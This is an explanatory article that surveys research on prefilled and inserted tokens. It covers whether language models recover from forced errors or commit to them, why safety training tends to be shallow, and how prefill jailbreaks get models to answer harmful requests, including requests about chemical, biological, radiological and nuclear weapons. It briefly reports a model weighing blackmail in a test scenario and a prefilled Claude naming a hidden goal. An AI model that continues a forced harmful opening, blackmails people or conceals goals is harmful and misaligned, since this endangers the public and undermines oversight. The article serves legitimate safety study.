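# Forced and prefilled tokens as tests of recovery and commitment in language models

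## What it means to insert text into a model's output

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. Usually that text is a user's request followed by what the model has already written in reply. But the person who runs the model can also write part of the reply, and the model then continues from words it did not choose. Developers do this to control the format of an answer, and attackers do it to get past refusals. Researchers use it to test whether a model corrects a bad start, continues it, defends it or disowns it.

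Inserted text is any text that someone other than the model places in the model's part of a conversation. Each of its tokens is a forced token, meaning that someone fixed it instead of letting the model sample it. The most common form is the prefill, which is text at the start of the model's answer or reasoning from which the model must continue.

### Tokens, sampling and the chat template

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The one for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models contains 201,088, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given a stretch of text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take the words "So long and thanks for" as their example. With a toy vocabulary of four words, the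 next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If x stands for the request and yₜ for the token at position t of the reply, then

yₜ ~ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sign ~ means "drawn from". A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution by dividing the scores before the softmax. In the toy example, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" to 0.95. Unless the temperature is close to zero, the same request can produce different replies on different runs, so a single continuation from inserted text is weak evidence of anything. Experimenters need many.

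The formula also applies to chats. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* points out that a chat is still one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. The chat template is the set of formatting rules that joins the messages and puts marker tokens around them to show which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. The template typically ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

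Models that reason step by step before they answer need further markers for that reasoning, which is called the chain of thought. The gpt-oss format, for example, has one channel for reasoning and another for the answer that users see. Developers format their question-and-answer training data with the template, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes modern models as following it with perfect consistency. The markers show the model whose turn it is, but not who actually wrote the text.

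### What a prefill changes

Suppose that someone fixes the first k tokens of the reply, written here with a hat. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, who study jailbreaks that open the model's answer with apparent agreement, express the change in one line:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

When the first k tokens are forced, sampling begins at token k + 1. The network, its parameters and the sampling rule don't change, so the probabilities for what follows are the same as if the model had sampled those k tokens itself. The model can therefore recognise inserted text only from the text itself, for example from an unfamiliar style or a claim it would have been unlikely to make.

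Models also normally continue from other people's words during training. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true preceding tokens, never from its own earlier guesses. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing.

Most prefilling is routine. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended starting the answer with an opening brace so that the model would write a JSON object, a structured format that programs can read, without an introduction. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, developers also used prefills to resume interrupted replies and avoid needless refusals. However, the company's models since Claude 4.6 reject a prefill of the final turn. People who run benchmarks can begin every answer with a phrase such as "The answer is:", an option described in lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*.

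Some forced text comes from a model's own developers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two cases in a family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. To switch reasoning off, the chat template inserts an empty reasoning block, and the model goes directly to its answer. When the reasoning exceeds a limit set by the user, the developers halt it and insert the sentence "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". The model then answers from the reasoning it has done so far. The Qwen team did not explicitly train the model to do this; the ability emerged once the model had learned to respond both with and without reasoning. In these cases the developer wants the model to continue from the inserted text, so continuation is not in itself a defect.

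### Where the text goes, and how it gets there

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models low-stakes questions, such as whether they would choose indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's choice was stable. They then inserted text in three places to argue for one of the options.

In one experiment, the prefill supplied roughly the first 25 words of the answer and ended mid-sentence. With a reasoning model, prefilling the answer in Hugging Face's software closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot reason before continuing the answer. If it then does badly, the loss of its reasoning may be partly responsible.

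Inserting text into the reasoning leaves the reasoning block open, so the model can keep reasoning and change course before it answers. Not every provider allows such insertions. For closed models, Wang and colleagues had to open an imitation thinking block inside the visible answer, which they concede is not equivalent to the hidden reasoning.

The third place to insert text is an earlier assistant turn. The researchers fabricated a complete reply, added a follow-up message from the user and let the model write a new turn. The model therefore has no unfinished sentence to continue. OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning from past assistant turns, so at least in the gpt-oss format, missing reasoning doesn't distinguish the fabricated reply from a genuine one.

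Unlike a prefill, an edit requires prior output from the model. The experimenter changes or adds a step in existing reasoning, discards everything after it and has the model continue. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a similar method. The researchers cut a chain of thought just after its first wrong step, then checked whether the model recognised the error in its next step and corrected it in the one after.

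In resampling, the experimenter cuts the model's output at a chosen point, has the model generate many new continuations, and compares their outcomes, so no one has to write any text to insert. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) drew 100 continuations from just before each sentence of a model's reasoning. A sentence mattered if the outcomes change when the model writes something different in its place.

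### Five ways to continue from a wrong answer

Suppose that a user asks for 17 × 3. The answer is 51, and a capable model left to itself will give it. Now someone fixes the opening of the answer as "54, because". The model might continue in any of these ways:

| Continuation after "54, because" | What becomes of the 54 | Term |
|---|---|---|
| "no, that is wrong: 10 × 3 is 30 and 7 × 3 is 21, so the answer is 51." | The model corrects it openly | Recovery |
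| "10 × 3 is 30 and 7 × 3 is 21. The answer is 51." | The model silently ignores it | Recovery |
| "17 threes make 54. One more three would make 57." | The model carries it forward into new arithmetic | Commitment |
| "10 × 3 is 30 and 7 × 3 is 24, and 30 + 24 is 54." | The model invents a false product to justify it | Commitment, with rationalization |
| "I did not write that 54. Someone put it there." | The model disowns it | Detection |

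Recovery means returning to the answer or conduct that the model would have produced without the inserted text. The model may do this without any visible correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls it hidden self-correction when the final answer is right but the injected error remains uncorrected in the reasoning. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, models from the DeepSeek R1 family did this more than half the time and rarely corrected the error openly. A researcher who grades only final answers will not distinguish the first two rows of the table, while one who looks for an explicit correction in the next steps will miss hidden self-correction. This makes recovery rates from different papers hard to compare.

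Commitment means continuing in the direction the inserted text implies. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini carried errors forward. Given a partial solution with a wrong intermediate value, the model never disputed the value and based its later steps on it. In rationalization, the model goes further and produces reasons for an inserted statement that it did not reach by reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a related case, in which a model with an injected hint that the answer was 4 wrote a derivation that used spurious arithmetic to reach 4.

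If a prefill gives a number and breaks off at "because", the model needs to supply a reason to complete the sentence, so a false reason may reflect grammar as much as any tendency to defend the number. A prefill of "54" followed by a full stop would test that tendency more fairly.

Detection means correctly saying, usually when asked, that text in the model's own turn was inserted. It is separate from the final answer the model reaches. The last reply in the table doesn't show whether the model will go on to give 51, and a model that does give 51 may still claim, if asked, that it wrote the 54. Wang and colleagues asked the model in a follow-up turn whether it had written the inserted text. They also asked about text the model had written, because otherwise a model that always said the text was inserted would get a perfect score.

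Their other measure is resistance, which means ending on a position other than the one the inserted text argues for, whether or not the model detects the insertion. This is a looser standard than recovery. A final answer of 52 would count as resistance to the inserted 54 but not as recovery, which requires a return to 51. Hedging away from the inserted position also counts as resistance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion without resisting it, or resisted it without detecting it, in 32 to 40 percent of trials, depending on where the text was inserted, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

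### On-policy and off-policy text

In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system selects its next action. A language model's policy is its distribution over next tokens. Macar and colleagues call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before it, and off-policy otherwise. For a capable model, "54, because" is off-policy as an answer to 17 × 3, but it might be on-policy for a small model that often gets multiplication wrong. The researchers also treat a sentence as off-policy if they took it from a different context, even when the same model wrote it.

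Whether inserted text is handwritten or sampled from the model affects what an experiment can show. In scenarios where a model had to decide whether to blackmail someone, Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage it. These often fitted badly with the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or soon overwrote them. The researchers also sampled many candidate sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These on-policy replacements had a much larger effect on the final decision.

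When a model recovers from the 54, there are at least two possible explanations. It may check its arithmetic, in which case it should also catch its own slips. Or it may react only to text that looks out of place, in which case the result doesn't show that it would catch its own mistakes, which by definition do not look out of place. On-policy text avoids this ambiguity, but it limits the experimenter to what the model produces unaided, which rules out many of the situations safety testers most want to examine. Wang and colleagues say prefills appeal to evaluators because they can put a model into a rare state without waiting for it to get there by itself.

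### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theoretical work can explain why a model trained to predict text would continue from a bad start or correct it, but not how often a particular model does either. Jailbreak experiments measure how often an opening that implies agreement leads to a harmful answer, but they don't show whether the model failed to detect the problem or detected it and continued anyway. Researchers who study internal activations can look for that difference inside the network. Training experiments provide better evidence about causes, because the experimenter changes the training data and checks whether the model recovers more often.

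Editing a model's reasoning tests whether a sentence changes the outcome, but the result is open to doubt when the inserted text is off-policy, meaning text the model would be unlikely to write itself. Resampling removes much of this doubt for sentences the model would write anyway. In self-recognition tests, researchers can compare the detection rate with the false alarm rate, but a model that correctly answers a direct question might not have raised the matter unprompted. Safety evaluations show how a model behaves after someone else has put it in a compromising position, and the results are harder to interpret if the model can tell that this has happened. The rules of commercial APIs, the interfaces through which developers send requests to a model, establish only who can insert text and where.

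## Why a model might continue or correct inserted text

Teacher forcing never exposes a language model to its own mistakes, but in use the model has to continue from them. Exposure bias is the harm that this mismatch may cause. A model with little practice at continuing from errors may follow one with another and drift further. Inserting a wrong statement into the model's answer creates the same situation on purpose.

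### Errors that compound

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that early mistakes could grow quickly because they lead a network into states that did not occur in training. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly gives the network either the true previous token or one of its own at each training position, and uses the network's own tokens more often as training goes on. On an image-captioning task, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random words in place of the network's own also raised the score, to 29.2, so part of the gain may come from training on noisy input.

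The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions, such as steering a car in a racing game. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the track sees views that the expert's driving never produced. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the resulting extra cost that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

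cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

where T is the number of steps and ε is the learner's error rate in situations that the expert encounters. The intuition is that a first error can happen at any of T steps, with probability at most ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be only Tε.

The same paper gives conditions under which the cost grows in proportion to T. The expert must be able to recover within a few steps of a learner's mistake, and the learner must have a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. Training only on correct examples does not guarantee that low error rate.

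### Errors that fade

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether language models actually drift like this. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either genuine text or text it had generated itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations from genuine text should have been much better. Automatic measures of quality and diversity showed an advantage of about 1 percent at most, which did not grow as the opening lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters saw a gap of about 1 percent in quality and 3 percent in consistency with the opening.

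The researchers also shuffled the words of the genuine text. This lowered the quality score more, by about 6 percent with 20 shuffled tokens and 10 percent with 60. But the loss shrank as the model wrote more text of its own after the shuffled part, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery.

The self-recovery that He and colleagues measure is a return to fluent prose, not to a correct answer. Their score measures overlap with real articles, so a model could do well on it while getting every date wrong. They also concede that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their test. The result is good evidence that errors don't inevitably snowball into nonsense, but much weaker evidence that a model would return to 51 after an inserted 54.

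### Both pictures in numbers

If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and can never recover, the chance that a 200-step output is still correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular form of this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who used it in 2023 to claim that such models were doomed to fail on long outputs.

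Now let an off-track model return with probability r at each step. If e is the chance of going wrong and xₜ the probability of being off track at step t, then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)xₜ + e(1 − xₜ)

In the long run, x settles at e / (e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8 percent. The chance of an output with no errors in its 200 steps is still 13 percent, but the model now has a 95 percent chance of being on track at the end.

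A forced error sets the starting value of x to 1. With a return probability of r = 0.2, the model has a 34 percent chance of being off track after five steps and a 5.6 percent chance after twenty. The table compares three values of r, keeping e at 1 percent.

| Chance of return per step | Off track at step 200 after a correct start | Off track 20 steps after a forced error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 100% |
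| 0.01 | 49% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 5.6% |

The middle row has the same structure as an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite to show that quadratic growth can occur. In that example, a learner that errs 1 percent of the time on a correct history would make about 76 mistakes in 200 steps, rather than the 2 that a constant 1 percent error rate would produce. The number of mistakes therefore depends heavily on the return probability, which the error rate on correct text doesn't measure.

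The calculation relies on assumptions that do not hold for real text. It assumes that the two probabilities are the same at every step and that the next state depends only on the current one, so earlier mistakes have no influence beyond the model's current state.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on keeping a running sum over many turns, with all the numbers supplied. The researchers filled in the earlier assistant turns themselves, making a chosen share of the sums wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though they were scored only on whether they had updated the previous total correctly. Larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning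 had made these models focus more on solving the task and less on continuing the context, or that the models worked out each turn afresh because the software removed their earlier reasoning.

Similarly, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks was almost perfect for short sequences, then collapsed faster than it would if errors were independent.

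In other respects the simple formula is too pessimistic. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that most tokens follow easily from their neighbours, and cite studies in which only 5 to 10 percent carry the real risk of error. If only 18 of the 200 steps could go wrong, each with a 1 percent chance, the output would be entirely correct 83 percent of the time. But a mistake at one of those steps would do lasting damage, because later text would stay consistent with it. Their argument combines other people's findings, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

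The kind of text also matters. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models how strongly each position depends on earlier ones. An error stays local when dependence is local, which the paper assumes is true of code, but one early error can spoil a whole text in which everything depends on everything else, such as a poem. Code is a debatable example of local dependence, since a wrong definition at the top of a program can break every later line that uses it.

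### Inserted text as evidence about the speaker

A model may also continue from an error because continuing is the best prediction. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, so predicting it well requires working out which kind wrote the context. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models infer properties of the context's likely author, such as beliefs and goals, and that these inferences shape the text they predict next.

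Suppose that 1 percent of writers are careless and get half their calculations wrong, while the rest get one in 100 wrong. With no other evidence, the next calculation has about a 1.5 percent chance of being wrong. Then the writer states that 17 × 3 is 54. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 1 to 34 percent, and the chance of another error rises to 17 percent. After a second wrong calculation, these figures are 96 and 48 percent. A model that predicts this text well should make more mistakes after each one it reads, which is the pattern Sinha and colleagues found.

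In general, for a type of speaker c, the alternative c′ and the text x,

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The left side is the odds of speaker c over speaker c′ after reading the text. The first term on the right is the odds before reading it, and the second is how much better c explains the text than c′ does. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses this equation to model how language models adopt a persona from examples in their context. It adds a discount, so each further example counts for less than it would for an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

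Exposure bias implies that the model becomes less competent after an error, whereas inference about the speaker implies that it competently continues the wrong document.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to chat assistants. On their view, later training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a model learned to simulate in pretraining. In one example, they prefilled the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the start of a sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model named making paperclips as the goal, then gave the user a harmless answer. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training rewarded this goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar stories about AI. But the prefilled text broke off where grammar required a goal, so the example is better evidence about where the content came from than about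 how readily the model adopts a new character.

A model that infers the speaker from the text goes wrong when nobody with the relevant knowledge chose that text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model, which doesn't know where the prize is, then picks a box at random. Every opened box in its training data contained the prize, so after its own choice it predicts the prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is still one half.

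In their notation, θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box. Ordinary conditioning computes P(θ | a), which treats the choice as evidence about the location. The correct quantity for an uninformed choice is

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

where do(a) means that something outside the expert's usual process fixed the action. A forced token calls for the same treatment if the person who inserted it chose it without regard to the truth. But ordinary next-token prediction conditions on every token alike.

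The two calculations agree when the model can observe everything relevant to the choice. The question "What is 17 × 3?" determines its answer, so an inserted 54 need not mislead a model that can multiply. But if the inserted text is a stranger's birthday, the model has nothing to check it against. Commitment should therefore be stronger on questions where the model is uncertain. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs made such delusions less severe in a game about guessing a padlock's code.

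### Why safety training may leave this untouched

Developers start from a base model, which has had only pretraining, and train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This training might also stop the model from continuing a harmful opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, to test how far into a response the training has an effect.

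Their measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the next token v, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when P gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under Q. Suppose that the safety-trained model (P) opens with a refusal with probability 0.9 and the base model (Q) with probability 0.1, and that both otherwise open with the same word of agreement. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. It is zero at any later position where both models give the same probabilities.

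Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in an answer, they measured how much a safety-trained model's next-token distribution diverged from its base model's, given the request and the answer so far. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Further into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted almost what the base model would. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

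A base model will also continue a refusal. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers forced it to open with a refusal, the figure fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the refusal's wording. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making a model likely to open with a refusal, which the model then continues as it would other text.

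Qi and colleagues explain why training might produce only this. People who write example answers rarely begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for its own responses, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it has almost no harmful openings to learn to recover from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model learns to imitate a written refusal, the training signal on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At p = 0.1 the signal is 0.9, but at p = 0.99 it is only 0.01. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so it learns little from the later tokens. Their theorem assumes that p comes close to 1, but they describe measured values of around 0.5 as high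 for open-ended text. At that level the signal is weaker but still about 0.5, so the argument better explains why a model would learn more from early tokens than why it would learn nothing from later ones.

The 2024 measurement has limits. The harmful answers came from a different model, so they may have been off-policy for Llama and Gemma. Divergence may also fall later in an answer because the preceding words leave fewer plausible next tokens for any model. The result also covers only two small models from that period. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a training method that presents examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between positions 20 and 100. Shallow alignment is therefore a common but not a necessary outcome of training, and Qi and colleagues themselves proposed a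 remedy that trains models to refuse after a harmful start.

### What each account predicts

The accounts predict different results when the inserted text is longer, comes later, or is something the model would be less likely to write.

| Account | Longer insertion | Later insertion | Less typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure bias | More errors afterwards | Less total damage, since fewer steps remain | More errors, since the text is less familiar |
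| Recovery at a constant rate | No change, since only the current state counts | Less time to recover before the end | No change |
| Inference about the speaker | More commitment, in shrinking increments | Less commitment, since more of the model's own text counts against the insertion | More commitment if the text suggests a different speaker |
| Shallow safety training (harmful requests only) | A steep rise over the first few tokens, then little change | Little protection, since training barely changed later positions | Little change once the model is past the refusal opening |

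Varying only the length of the forced text is a poor way to distinguish shallow training from inference about the speaker. Qi and colleagues found that harmful answers became more common as they forced more harmful tokens, which fits both explanations. Varying the position of the harmful text distinguishes them better. Lyu and colleagues report that a short harmful passage can turn a response harmful even after a long refusal, as shallow training predicts. The simplest version of inference about the speaker does not predict this, because a long refusal should be strong evidence of a speaker who refuses. That explanation would fit the result only if recent text counted for much more than earlier text.

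Less typical text is stronger evidence about the speaker when one speaker is much more likely than another to produce it. Random words are improbable from anyone, so they provide little evidence about who wrote them. A glaring arithmetic error might suggest a careless writer, who will make more errors, or a textbook that shows a common mistake and then corrects it. The same inserted error could therefore lead the model to commit to it or recover from it, depending on which kind of document the model treats as more likely. This account is hard to refute unless researchers can estimate those probabilities separately, before they see how the model continues.

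## Jailbreak experiments that begin the answer for the model

A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request that it would normally refuse. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the answer, so that the model appears to have agreed already. These experiments help us study recovery because we usually know that a safety-trained model would refuse without the prefill. We can therefore count a return to refusing as recovery and supplying the harmful content as commitment.

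Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that a judge considers harmful and useful. An attacker would want to know this rate, but it is a weaker measure of recovery than it might seem.

### From open models to commercial APIs

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tested the method on small open-weight models. According to an automated judge, Meta's Llama-2 7B complied with none of 485 harmful requests without a prefill and 66 percent with one. One of the researchers read the same responses and put the second figure at 91 percent. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested closed models whose APIs accepted prefills. They reported that a prefill combined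 with a specially written prompt succeeded on all 50 of their requests against Anthropic's Claude models of the time. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, found large differences between six models accessed through APIs. One fixed opening succeeded on 91 percent of requests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 4 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Openings optimised for each request succeeded on 99.6 percent with DeepSeek V3 but only 12 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, showed that the attack can take little effort. They tried three simple prefills per request, and at least one worked on 99 percent of requests with Qwen3-8B, 90 percent with Llama-3.1-8B and 22 percent with Google's Gemma-7B.

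Two control experiments by Li and colleagues help explain these results. When they prefilled irrelevant text, the success rate was between 1 and 8 percent, so inserting text isn't enough by itself to disable refusal. When they instead used the user's message to ask the model to begin with a particular opening, the rate was about 1 percent or less. The model can still refuse such an instruction from the first word, whereas a prefill has already fixed how the response begins. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that the model still represents the request internally as harmful while it complies, so it doesn't seem to mistake the request for a harmless one.

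### Fifty models and 115 attempts per request

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Struppek and colleagues presented the largest study of prefill attacks so far. They tested 23 strategies on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared five variants of every strategy, making 115 attempts per request.

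Two automated judges scored the responses. One, a safety model from OpenAI, rated how much each response helped with the harmful request from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a success. The other, Qwen3Guard, gave only a yes or no. In the main results, a response counts as a success only if both judges agree. The judges' input left out the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not make a response look harmful.

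To separate the effect of the prefill from the effect of repeated tries, the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. They divided these responses into 23 groups of five, to match the 23 strategies, and compared the best group with the best strategy. For six large models, the table shows the percentage of requests on which at least one try succeeded.

| Model | No prefill, best group of 5 | Best strategy, 5 variants | No prefill, all 115 tries | All strategies, 115 tries |
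|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54 | 96 | 83 | 99 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8 | 92 | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning bypassed | 15 | 91 | 30 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6 | 87 | 7 | 97 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16 | 74 | 16 | 96 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32 | 0.6 | 75 |

The best single strategy succeeded on 74 to 96 percent of requests for five of the six models. (The paper's main text gives a success rate above 90 percent for Qwen3-Next Instruct, but the detailed results give 87.) With all the strategies available, the success rate was close to 100 percent for the same five models. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, but at least one attempt succeeded on 75 percent of requests. A second set of 313 requests, covering a wider range of harms, gave broadly similar results.

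Repeated attempts explain little of this for most of the models. In 115 attempts without a prefill, Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a harmful response to only 9 percent of requests. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, because repetition alone succeeded on 83 percent of requests. For that model, the five-try columns better show the effect of the prefill, which raised the success rate from 54 to 96 percent.

Larger models were no safer when their answers were prefilled. Without prefills, the share of requests that obtained a harmful response within 115 tries fell with size among the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 models, from 93 percent at 8 billion parameters to 81 percent at 70 billion and 67 percent at 405 billion. With prefills, the figures were 98, 98 and 97 percent. Rates this close to 100 percent could hide some differences, but the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models had lower rates, and theirs rose with size,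 from 70 percent for the smallest model to 84 percent for the largest. Vega and colleagues had found the opposite for Llama-2, where the attack succeeded on 66 percent of requests with the 7B model and 51 percent with the 13B, though they compared only two sizes and used one judge.

The content of the prefill mattered much more. Averaged over the six models in the table, a generic statement of agreement succeeded on 19.6 percent of requests, and one that named the request succeeded on 47.1 percent. The best strategy averaged 73.7 percent, while strategies that scrambled or broke up the text did badly. This is roughly what one would expect if a model infers from the text what kind of speaker it is continuing. A speaker who has named a weapon and promised to explain it has fewer harmless ways to continue than one who has only offered to help.

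The style of a prefill may also affect whether it works. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that a trivial formatting change raised the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 61 to 98 percent. They suggest that models may reject prefills that look too unlike their usual output, and report that none of the three models they tested naturally used the field's standard opening, even for harmless requests. Some apparent recoveries may therefore be reactions to off-policy text.

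### What a high success rate leaves open

Most of these figures count a request as a success if any attempt on it works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.2 and K = 5, the attack success rate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, even though the model would recover from the prefill four times out of five. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a success rate of 1 percent per try becomes about 60 percent over 90 tries.

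Real tries are not independent, because some requests and some variants work better than others, but the results still limit what share of individual responses could have been harmful. For GLM-4.7, the best strategy worked on 74 percent of requests, meaning that at least one of the five variants succeeded on each of those requests. The share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 15 to 74 percent. When the rate is 100 percent over 115 attempts, the lower limit is one harmful response in 115, or just under 1 percent. Counting a request as a success if any attempt works is a reasonable measure of danger, since an attacker needs only one success, but a poor measure of how often a model recovers.

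Repeated tries can produce successes even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording. With one try each, none succeeded. With 100 tries each, half the requests succeeded at least once as scored by a language-model judge, and all of them did as scored by a simple check for refusal phrases, although some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated. It therefore matters that Struppek and colleagues gave their baseline an equal number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a one-try rate and an any-try rate measure different things, so comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

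The results for Claude show that studies can be hard to compare. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed up to 10 restarts to reach 100 percent success on Claude 2.0 and 100 restarts on Claude 2.1, where their judge, GPT-4, wrongly counted several responses as successful. They also reported 100 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the optimised prefills of Li and colleagues succeeded on only 23 percent of requests with that model. The two teams used different prompts, requests and judges, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

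An attack can also fail without the model recovering. On the scale that Struppek and colleagues used, a response with moderately useful instructions scores 3 and counts as a failed attack, even though the model did not refuse. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude's answers to their optimised prefills often broke off after a few words, and suspected that a separate filter had stopped them. If so, the attack failed but the model itself did not recover. To measure recovery, a researcher would need to count the responses that return to a refusal and record how much harmful text comes first.

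### How much depends on the judge

The choice of judge can change the result as much as the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0 percent by the check for refusal phrases and 2.7 percent by the language-model judge. They read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving harmful help.

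Automated judges can also mistake harmful responses for safe ones. Vega and colleagues compared their automated judge with a human reading of the Llama-2 7B responses and found that 31 percent of all responses were harmful but had been labeled safe by the judge. They believe it relied too heavily on apologies and refusal phrases, even when harmful instructions surrounded them. This kind of error would overstate recovery, because harmful responses that contain refusal phrases would be counted as refusals.

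Requiring two judges to agree guards against some false alarms, but it can greatly lower the measured success rate. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best strategy had a success rate of 88 percent according to one of Struppek and colleagues' judges and 97 percent according to the other, but only 32 percent when both had to accept the same response. With all strategies available, the figures were 96, 100 and 75 percent. The two judges must often have flagged different responses, so much of this model's apparent robustness depends on the rule for combining their verdicts.

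Other developers had edited the parameters of some versions of the same models to remove their refusals. These versions, which received no prefill and had five tries per request, provide a useful comparison.

| Model | Best prefill strategy, 5 variants | Refusals removed, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning bypassed | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 87% | 92% |
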